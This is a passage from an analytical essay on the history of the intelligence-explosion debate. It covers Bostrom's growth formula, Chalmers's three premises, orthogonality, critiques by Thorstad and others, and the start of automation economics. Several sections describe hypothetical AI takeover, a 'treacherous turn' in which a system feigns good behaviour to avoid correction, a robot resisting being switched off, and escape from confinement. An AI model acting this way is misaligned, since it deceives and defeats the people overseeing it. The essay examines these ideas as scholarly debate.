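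According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that new S-curves replace old ones and that the final ceiling lies beyond the singularity. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. He is surely right that a ceiling exists, but his method is bad at finding it. His S-curve for world population levels off below about 10 billion when he fits it to data since 1900, but at 1.75 trillion when he fits it to the past two thousand years. He also forecast in 2005 that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would reach only 33 per cent within ten years and then pause, but about two thirds of the world's people were online by 2024.

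### What the authors thought was at stake

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to You On AI's *I. J. Good*, he later thought that "survival" should read "extinction". He had already written in 1959 that people would no longer need to work and that the result might be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he predicted that robots would cause unemployment, and hoped that the machines would suggest political and economic remedies for it. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

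Solomonoff worried more about speed. He imagined a century of inventions, from aeroplanes to the hydrogen bomb, arriving in one year, and pointed out that people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. Intelligent machines could predict the effects of a policy, but he was not sure anyone would use those predictions wisely.

Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until "true" technological unemployment arrived, but he treated this as a symptom of the approaching singularity and gave it only a few lines. He thought extinction was possible and perhaps not the worst outcome, since superhuman minds might use minds like ours as components. He had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building AI, but a reviewer pointed out that it could create a sinister elite. Kurzweil was more optimistic. He accepted that unenhanced people would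 lose control of progress, but he expected humans to merge with their machines, so the resulting civilisation would still be human.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on the goals that designers give the first superintelligence. He thought it might arrive within days of human-level AI and be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. Its goals need not resemble human ones. In his example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

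Bostrom argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. An agent that wants X will not choose to become one that wants Y, because X would then be less likely to happen. The same reasoning applies to the paperclip maker, however, so a mistake in the original goal would be just as permanent.

He also warned that the creators might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. He argued that everyone should have a significant share of the benefits, which might be so large that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. If so, including everyone matters more than dividing the benefits equally.

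Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care". He reasoned that someone would build it eventually, and that it could then protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both risks. But this argument assumes that hurrying does not make the superintelligence more dangerous, and designers who hurry have less time to get its goals right.

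## 2008 to 2014: Chalmers, Bostrom and the case for danger

In 2003 Bostrom assumed that the first superintelligence could defeat any attempt to stop it. The economist Robin Hanson thought this very unlikely. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a nickname for a very sudden intelligence explosion.

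### One project or the whole economy

In Yudkowsky's scenario, as the mathematician Häggström (2013) summarises it, one team's AI sets off an intelligence explosion and within weeks or even hours becomes clever enough to take over the world.

Hanson agreed that machines might one day do nearly all mental work and make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small project could outgrow everyone else put together. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many different tasks, each of which needs its own well-made mental tools. To get better at everything, a project would have to improve thousands of these tools, and no single insight would do that. Better software would also help its rivals write better software. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide from 2014, Hanson asked why other tools that help to make tools had not led to explosive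 growth. His example was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, while an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system making the improvements. As evidence from evolution, he noted that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet humans have gone to the Moon. Hanson argued instead that a small change in the brain let people copy one another's inventions, and that the rest of the advance came from this copying.

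The dispute therefore depends on how much of AI's progress comes from insights that one team can keep to itself. If one project can leap ahead, the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals of its machine. If growth spreads through the economy, many machines and owners compete, and people would feel the effects first in their wages and property. Hanson still thought in 2014 that software might need centuries to rival human abilities. That now looks far too slow, but he could still be right that growth will spread through the economy.

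### Chalmers's three premises

The argument that Chalmers published in 2010 does not depend on who was right. He uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

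Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", so a war or a successful ban would not refute it. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he is much more cautious about dates than Good, Vinge or Kurzweil.

Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. A critic could answer that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, or that part of the mind is not physical and no machine can copy it. Chalmers could not rule this out but saw little evidence for it. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but progress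 since then has made the premise much easier to accept.

The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because a more exact simulation of an average brain is no more intelligent than that brain. It might run faster, though, or help researchers find an extendible method. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible. The AI systems of the 2020s came from machine learning, and developers have repeatedly made them more capable by improving the training. The premise could still fail if human intelligence lay just below an upper limit, but that would be an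 odd coincidence.

The third premise is Good's argument with the missing step filled in. Suppose the first AI+ (AI₁) is δ times as intelligent as its creator (AI₀). If its ability to design intelligent systems is also at least δ times as great, it can create an AI₂ at least δ times as intelligent as itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each of its successors.

The proportionality thesis is the assumption that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last (δ = 1.1), intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis fails if the gains keep halving, as in the earlier objection to Good.

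Chalmers has only modest evidence for the thesis. He observes that Turing differed relatively little in ability from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal at one moment in history, but not that the next step will be as easy as the last. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this point.

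The argument can also do without the word "intelligence", which some people doubt is a single measurable thing. Any ability will serve if it amplifies itself. Programming may be one, because a system that programs better than people could write a system that programs better still. Chalmers uses this version to sort the things that could go wrong:

- Structural obstacles keep the ability from amplifying itself. There may be a ceiling near the human level, people may be unable to take the first step, or returns may diminish, which he considers the most serious of these.
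- Correlation obstacles make the explosion less interesting. A system might become ever better at programming without getting much better at science or persuasion.
- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Energy might run out, governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor is not in its interest.

Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen, though he was not confident of this. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not impose one because, as Vinge had argued, a ban would help foreign rivals.

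Together, the three premises imply that superintelligence will exist within a few centuries, unless a defeater intervenes. This conclusion is compatible with slow progress shared by many projects, and with a harmless outcome. Chalmers derives "soon after" in the third premise only by adding that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than brains do. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom adequately supports the growth assumptions that an explosion requires.

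### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom took up the question of speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Neither has a unit, so the formula cannot produce a forecast, but it does show how much depends on the way the two quantities change.

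Suppose that an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that O equals I. Measure time in years, and let I start at 1 and R at 2. If R stays at 2, then

dI/dt = I/2, which gives I = e^(t/2)

This is exponential growth, with intelligence doubling about every 17 months. Now suppose that each improvement makes the next one easier, so that R = 2/I. Then

dI/dt = I²/2, which gives I = 2/(2 − t)

and intelligence becomes infinite after two years. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that recalcitrance could also rise as the easy improvements run out. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = 2I, then dI/dt is always ½ and growth follows a straight line.

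| Years | Recalcitrance rises (2I) | Recalcitrance is constant (2) | Recalcitrance falls (2/I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 | 6 | 148 | – |

All three systems start out growing at 50 per cent a year and are still within 2 per cent of one another after three months, so it would be hard to tell an explosion from steady progress that early.

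*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that infinite growth is physically possible only if the time between one generation of AI and the next shrinks towards zero. If developers always need at least a week to train and test a new system, growth may be extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite on any date.

Bostrom called the rise from human level to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He thought a moderate or fast rise more likely than a slow one. He expected diminishing returns from drugs that improve thinking and, eventually, from simulated brains, so Benthall is unfair to say that he does not mention rising recalcitrance. But he thought recalcitrance might be low for AI, because a project could buy more hardware and a system that had learned to read could quickly absorb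 the internet. Optimisation power would meanwhile grow as success attracted investors. It would grow faster still after what he called the crossover, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

*Superintelligence 6* finds this case too weak to support its conclusion. A commenter on the guide asked why a human-level system would not already have read most of the internet before reaching that level. The objection was a good one, because developers did train language models on a large part of the internet while the models were still far less capable than people at most work. Gains of that kind come before a system reaches human level, so they cannot also come afterward.

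The guide also gives a reason to doubt that the crossover is close, using Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. A product that made the staff faster at everything would have a far larger effect. AI that can write code and run experiments is closer to that kind of product than a search engine is, so the crossover is easier to imagine now than it was in 2014.

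### From explosion to catastrophe

An intelligence explosion could be harmless or even wonderful, so the case for danger needs further steps. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a system could be far more intelligent than any person and devote itself entirely to counting grains of sand.

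Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An agent can achieve nearly any final goal more easily if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires more resources. For example, a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

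These two claims explain why the paperclip maker in Bostrom's 2003 paper is dangerous even though it isn't hostile to people. People use land and energy that could go into paperclips, and they might try to stop it. They will fail if an intelligence explosion has also given it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate the world.

The control problem is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Ordinary testing may not solve it. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, to avoid correction, and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it.

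Goertzel (2015), who develops AI himself, objected that Bostrom's arguments show a bad outcome to be possible but not likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint about how people use the orthogonality thesis. The objection is correct that "can go with any goal" is a claim about possibility. Developers do not pick goals at random, and they try hard to pick good ones, but they could cause a disaster without choosing a malicious goal. Chalmers, for example, would not expect people to survive in the long run if a superintelligence valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. The probability of disaster therefore depends largely on how reliably developers can give a system the goals they intend, which they can find out only by studying real systems.

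### Would a more intelligent machine be more moral?

Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers thinks that if Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring "a morality explosion along with it". David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any goals. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also warns that if Kant was right, machines able to reason their way to new values might abandon the ones their designers gave them.

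Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use the Kantian worry to challenge the logic of the standard argument. Its premises are that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too, and the second premise may be false of it. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may not be dangerous enough for the argument, since even programs that play Go far better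 than any person take only the board into account.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a system expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To realise this, it must consider the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not go a little further and realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

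In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the system could certainly think about ethics. It could understand that killing everyone causes enormous suffering, and still not care. Häggström relies on Bostrom's earlier point that an agent judges any change of goal by its current goal, so a paperclip maker would almost never choose to protect ecosystems instead.

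Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine, whose goal is to protect ecosystems, threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the same goal. If the paperclip maker agrees, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker gives up its goal because doing so produces more paperclips. Because even this change is instrumental, Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence in the argument.

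Häggström concedes that a Kantian could escape his reply, but only by assuming that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that knowing them is enough to make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three assumptions. Häggström also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

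His reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid, since instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough if it extends to the whole world and not just to a Go board. Müller and Cannon have a better case if real AI systems have no single fixed goal. Most people have none, which is partly why they can change their minds about what to live for, and machines that learn from human writing may resemble them. But their goals could also change for the worse, so this would make AI less predictable without making it safe. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or used AI could do very great damage, and they think the risk of extinction is worth investigating.

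A perfectly moral superintelligence might not spare people either. If the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible, the superintelligence would have a strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into "hedonium", Bostrom's word for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Hopes and precautions

Bostrom's answer to this problem was a compromise. Machines could turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and leave the Milky Way to people, other animals and their descendants, who could build "wonderful civilizations that could last for billions of years". The suggestion follows from his belief that an intelligence explosion would make resources so plentiful that people with conflicting values could each get nearly everything they wanted.

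He also considered a future with many competing machines, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Cheap copies of digital workers would push wages below what a person needs to live on. But total output would be so large that people could live very well on a small share of the income from capital, if they owned some capital or somebody gave them a share.

Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, or integration. He preferred integration, in which people would enhance their brains or move their minds onto computers and become superintelligent themselves. This would let them share as equals in what the machines achieved. Integration would depend on whether a copy of someone's mind on a computer would be conscious and still be the same person.

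As a precaution, he would prefer the first AI to be a simulated or enhanced human, because it would have familiar values. Failing that, he thinks developers should give the machine values that favour people and make the first systems averse to creating successors, so that researchers could study each generation before allowing the next.

Chalmers also wanted developers to keep early AI in a simulated world with no way out. Like Vinge, he thought a superintelligence would find a way to make people release it, even if they only observed it. But he thought the plan might work for weaker systems that knew very little about human beings. Developers have since done almost the opposite, by training AI on human writing and connecting it to the internet. Chalmers added that if the simulated beings were conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing the simulation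 down instead.

Bostrom likewise thought that confinement could only be temporary, and that the lasting solution was to give the machine the right goals. Nobody can write down everything that people value, so he favoured having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. He wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence, and projects to collaborate so that they would have less reason to hurry. He also proposed that developers build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Goertzel read the book as a case for heavy regulation, perhaps even for restricting advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers. Chalmers expected commercial and military competition to work against such precautions, since many of them slow a project down or limit what its AI can do.

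## 2012 to 2026: objections to the singularity hypothesis

How urgent the precautions are depends on whether superintelligence will arrive, and how quickly. Some critics deny that people will build superintelligence at all. Others expect it but deny that AI would improve itself at a runaway pace. Still others make the more modest objection that runaway improvement may be possible but nobody has given good reasons to expect it.

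### What would explode?

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's article but asked what it would mean for intelligence, as opposed to speed, to explode. He imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world that runs on ever faster computers. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside can at first follow events by recording them and playing them back slowly, but the society soon becomes too fast even for that. Because highly compressed information looks like random noise, they may not be able to tell that anything intelligent is going on. Neither group has then seen an intelligence explosion, even though computing speed has exploded.

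Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a ceiling. Noughts and crosses has a best strategy that no mind can improve on, however fast it thinks. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His measure runs from 0 to 1, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power.

Whether progress towards a ceiling counts as an explosion depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's score at time t is simply t, and perfect play scores 1. On this scale the program improves steadily until t = 1. On the scale 1/(1 − t), the same program scores 2 when t is 0.5, 10 when t is 0.9, and infinity when t reaches 1. Hutter finds the first scale more natural. He doubts that people are close to the ceiling, but he cannot rule it out.

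None of this rules out superintelligence or rapid change, and Hutter thought that this century might see a technological explosion that deserved the name singularity. He argued that nobody can say how fast intelligence is growing without first defining it. For practical purposes, it may be enough to look at a machine's effects, since someone who cannot follow its reasoning can still check whether its new drug works. Effects are also what would matter to the people left outside. They could watch in safety if a fixed amount of matter turned into better and better computers, but if the computers took over more and more matter, people would have to compete for resources with minds far more capable than their own.

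### The 2012 symposium

Hutter's paper was one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. Chalmers counted about fifteen as sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that superintelligence is impossible. An ordinary computer cannot create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, so he concluded that AI could never produce anything far more intelligent than itself. Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as computational power in this sense. Mice, average people and Einstein may all be equivalent to ordinary computers, so something much cleverer than Einstein could be too.

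The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains may converge on a limit. Chalmers's best reply was that AI might not need better algorithms. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Speed and numbers alone would put it at least as far above people as people are above dogs. If so, Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence makes little practical difference.

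Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores were rising by three points a decade and culture was developing too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level even without AI. Chalmers pointed out that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley objected with a parody of Good's argument. Define a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that the parody fails because pupils' brains limit what better teaching can achieve. But it has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot make Good's argument convincing.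 His argument also needs evidence about how much AI research gains from better researchers.

Another sceptic, the engineer Igor Aleksander, thought that designing a superhuman machine would require complete knowledge of the human mind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave a similar reason in his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, which called true AI "utterly implausible". He believed nobody had any idea how to begin building it, partly because people understand so little about how their own brains work. This is a denial of superintelligence itself, and it has become less convincing. Chalmers had already pointed out that machine learning could take a different route from human intelligence, and it since has.

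### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He denied only that it would improve itself at a runaway pace, and gave six reasons. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to all six, although he had raised nearly the same objections himself in 2015.

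Walsh argues that speed alone does not produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently. Yampolskiy's answer is hard to believe, but Walsh's comparison is unfair anyway, because an AI that had already matched human researchers would be more like a chess player than a dog. Speeding it up would produce something like Chalmers's one-second Manhattan Project. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that, besides being faster, an AI might represent problems better than people do.

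Walsh also sees no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point, because it is just one part of a spectrum that begins with cockroaches. Yampolskiy replies by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. This may make human minds special in principle, but it has no bearing on how fast a machine with human abilities would improve. A simpler reply is that humans do the AI research, so AI that matches the researchers can take over their work, wherever their intelligence falls on the spectrum.

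Both men give most weight to a different objection, that the ability to do a task is not the same as the ability to get better at it. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people, not the speech recognisers, had improved deep learning. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition also be better than people at AI research, though he accepts that nobody knows how much room for improvement there is. The speech example is also dated, since AI now writes code and runs experiments.

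Walsh's argument from diminishing returns relies on the familiar example of gains that keep halving. Yampolskiy points out that gains can shrink forever and still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. The mathematics is correct, but the total grows very slowly. If the first improvement adds one unit, it takes 12,367 improvements to add ten units and about 272 million to add twenty. The growth would be explosive only if the improvements also arrived faster and faster.

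Walsh's remaining arguments are about limits on machine intelligence. Physical laws limit any machine, and complex systems may have limits of their own, just as people seem unable to maintain more than about 250 stable relationships. Some problems are also unsolvable for any ordinary computer, however fast. Yampolskiy replies that the physical limits may be too high to matter, and that a superintelligence does not have to solve unsolvable problems. He is right on both points, because a limit matters only if it is low, and people cannot solve those problems either. Walsh doubts that the limits must be high, but he has no evidence that they are low.

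### Benthall on prediction

Benthall looked for a ceiling in a single ability, prediction, because almost any plan depends on it. He reasoned that if a system cannot easily make itself better at predicting, it cannot set off an explosion on its own. His ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is the probability the predictor assigns to a hypothesis before it receives the data, and P(H|D) is the probability it assigns afterwards. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable the data are overall.

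The system could try to improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could try to improve its prior, but it could not do this by thinking, because the prior is what it believes before it has any evidence. It could also collect better data. Data has no such limit, but the system would have to get it from the outside world, where new data may become harder to find.

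This argument is against a fast intelligence explosion and leaves superintelligence possible. It applies mainly to a system that works alone with fixed resources, while AI companies constantly buy more hardware and data. Knowing that there is a ceiling is also not enough to determine how far below it present systems are. Benthall calls the paper a refutation of Bostrom in its subtitle, but he admits in the text that the argument is not decisive.

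### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad published the most thorough of these critiques in 2024. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the further claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He believes this claim is false but argues only that its defenders have not justified it.

He first argues that the burden of proof is on defenders of the singularity hypothesis, because improbable claims need strong evidence and accelerating growth rarely lasts. For example, a famous model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026. The United Nations later projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

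But another acceleration may seem less improbable when compared with past changes in economic growth. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. If these are roughly right, growth has already jumped to a much faster rate twice, though this does not show that AI would cause a third jump.

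Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first and nobody puts them back. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, continued only because companies put far more people and money into research.

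### When harder research stops an explosion

Chip density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. The research needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. Whether that would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the research workforce grows.

If the first doubling takes two years, the next one takes two years multiplied by the growth factor of the research required and divided by the growth factor of the workforce.

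| Research needed for each doubling | Workforce after each doubling | Tenth doubling takes | First ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% more than the last | unchanged | 6.7 years | 39 years |
| 14% more than the last | 14% larger | 2 years | 20 years |
| 14% more than the last | twice as large | 5 days | 4.7 years |
| 2.5 times as much as the last | twice as large | 15 years | 67 years |

When the workforce grows by 14 per cent per doubling, progress keeps a constant pace, as it did under Moore's law. If AI does all the research, and each doubling lets twice as many AI researchers run for the same money, the tenth doubling takes only five days. The growing difficulty of research barely slows this explosion, because the first ten doublings take 4.7 years with it and would take 4.0 years without it. But if each doubling needs two and a half times as much research as the last, progress slows down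 even when the workforce doubles every time.

Thorstad is right that the remaining ideas are harder to find whoever is looking, but the number of researchers matters too. As he acknowledges, even some supporters of the singularity hypothesis include falling research productivity in their models. For AI software, researchers now try to measure the balance between these two effects directly with a quantity called r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once.

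The five-day doubling also rests on the assumption that AI researchers need only computing power, which Thorstad challenges with his argument about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. The minimum training time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is another such bottleneck.

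This argument is strong against infinite growth but weaker against dangerous growth. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, and if only a hundredth of the work could not be sped up, the maximum speed-up would be a hundredfold.

The objection from physical limits also depends on how close those limits are. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them together creates too much heat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He infers that any way of improving AI will eventually meet such obstacles. But Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from the ultimate physical limits that just approaching them would transform the world enough to resemble a singularity.

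### Do better components make AI more intelligent?

Thorstad also argues that large gains in hardware produce small gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey which found that performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

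This evidence depends on the choice of scale, a problem that Hutter and Walsh had both raised. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much a given amount of hardware adds to an AI's ability to do research, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on.

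### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks neither philosopher answers these objections. Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was his comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability in this example. Some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis purely in terms of design ability, but it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any.

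Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Thorstad considers some of them plausible but inadequate. An AI could read the whole Library of Congress, for example, but he points out that humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. He thinks other reasons, such as the suggestion that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion.

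Thorstad's sharpest criticism concerns Moore's law. Bostrom had suggested that if roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, recalcitrance must fall as capacity grows, and he thought the history of computing roughly fit this pattern. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. Each doubling of hardware came to need eighteen times as much research, so he concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

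Bostrom was wrong about constant effort, but Thorstad's conclusion does not follow for hardware. Recalcitrance, by his own definition, is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, not for one more doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew eighteenfold while the number of transistors per chip grew about three-million-fold, so the effort per additional transistor fell enormously. Recalcitrance rose only if intelligence grew far more slowly than the number of transistors, for instance by the same fixed amount with every doubling. Thorstad believes intelligence did grow that slowly, so this criticism depends on his disputed claim about hardware and intelligence.

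If Thorstad is right, the case for catastrophe needs more support. Slower growth would give rival projects time to compete and governments time to react, so a single machine would be less likely to dominate the world. People who expect a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion would have to show how less powerful systems could destroy humanity, perhaps through hacking, money or weapons. They would also have to explain why people should act now, when later generations may be richer and better informed. These are fair demands, but slower growth could still be fast. If AI took ten years to leave people far behind, predictions of an explosion within days would be wrong, but governments would still not have much time to react.

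### The missing evidence

Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objected that sixty years after Good's paper nobody had observed an intelligence explosion, or even an AI that kept improving itself without help. He reported that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off, and that human researchers had devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. His main argument was that the case for superintelligence remained speculative, though he also considered it unlikely in the near term. He thought that fear of it distracted people from visible harms, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

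As evidence of diminishing returns, El Louadi notes that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 over roughly the same period. But scores on such a test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

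He also observes that AI's performance had improved smoothly, with no sudden acceleration. This is evidence against an explosion already being under way in 2025, but only weak evidence about what happens later, because the hypothesis predicts a sharp acceleration only once AI does most of the research. El Louadi's strongest point is that people still controlled every stage of the work. The figures that AI companies published in 2026 on AI's share of their research are directly relevant to whether that is still true.

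## 2013 to 2026: economic models, from automating tasks to automating all work

Farm workers who lost their jobs to the tractor could move to work that no tractor could do. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) examined how much work computers would be unable to do. They estimated that about 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, and this became one of the most quoted figures in the debate about AI and work.

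### Why one estimate was 47 per cent and another 9 per cent

Frey and Osborne began by holding a workshop at Oxford University to identify the tasks that engineers could not yet automate. *The Future of Employment* lists three kinds: perceiving and handling irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes, being creative, and dealing with other people. They thought it was already technically possible to automate almost everything else, given enough data.

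With the engineers' help, they then labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. A statistical program learned from these examples how the labels depended on an occupation's need for dexterity, creativity and social skill, then estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47 per cent were people in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent.

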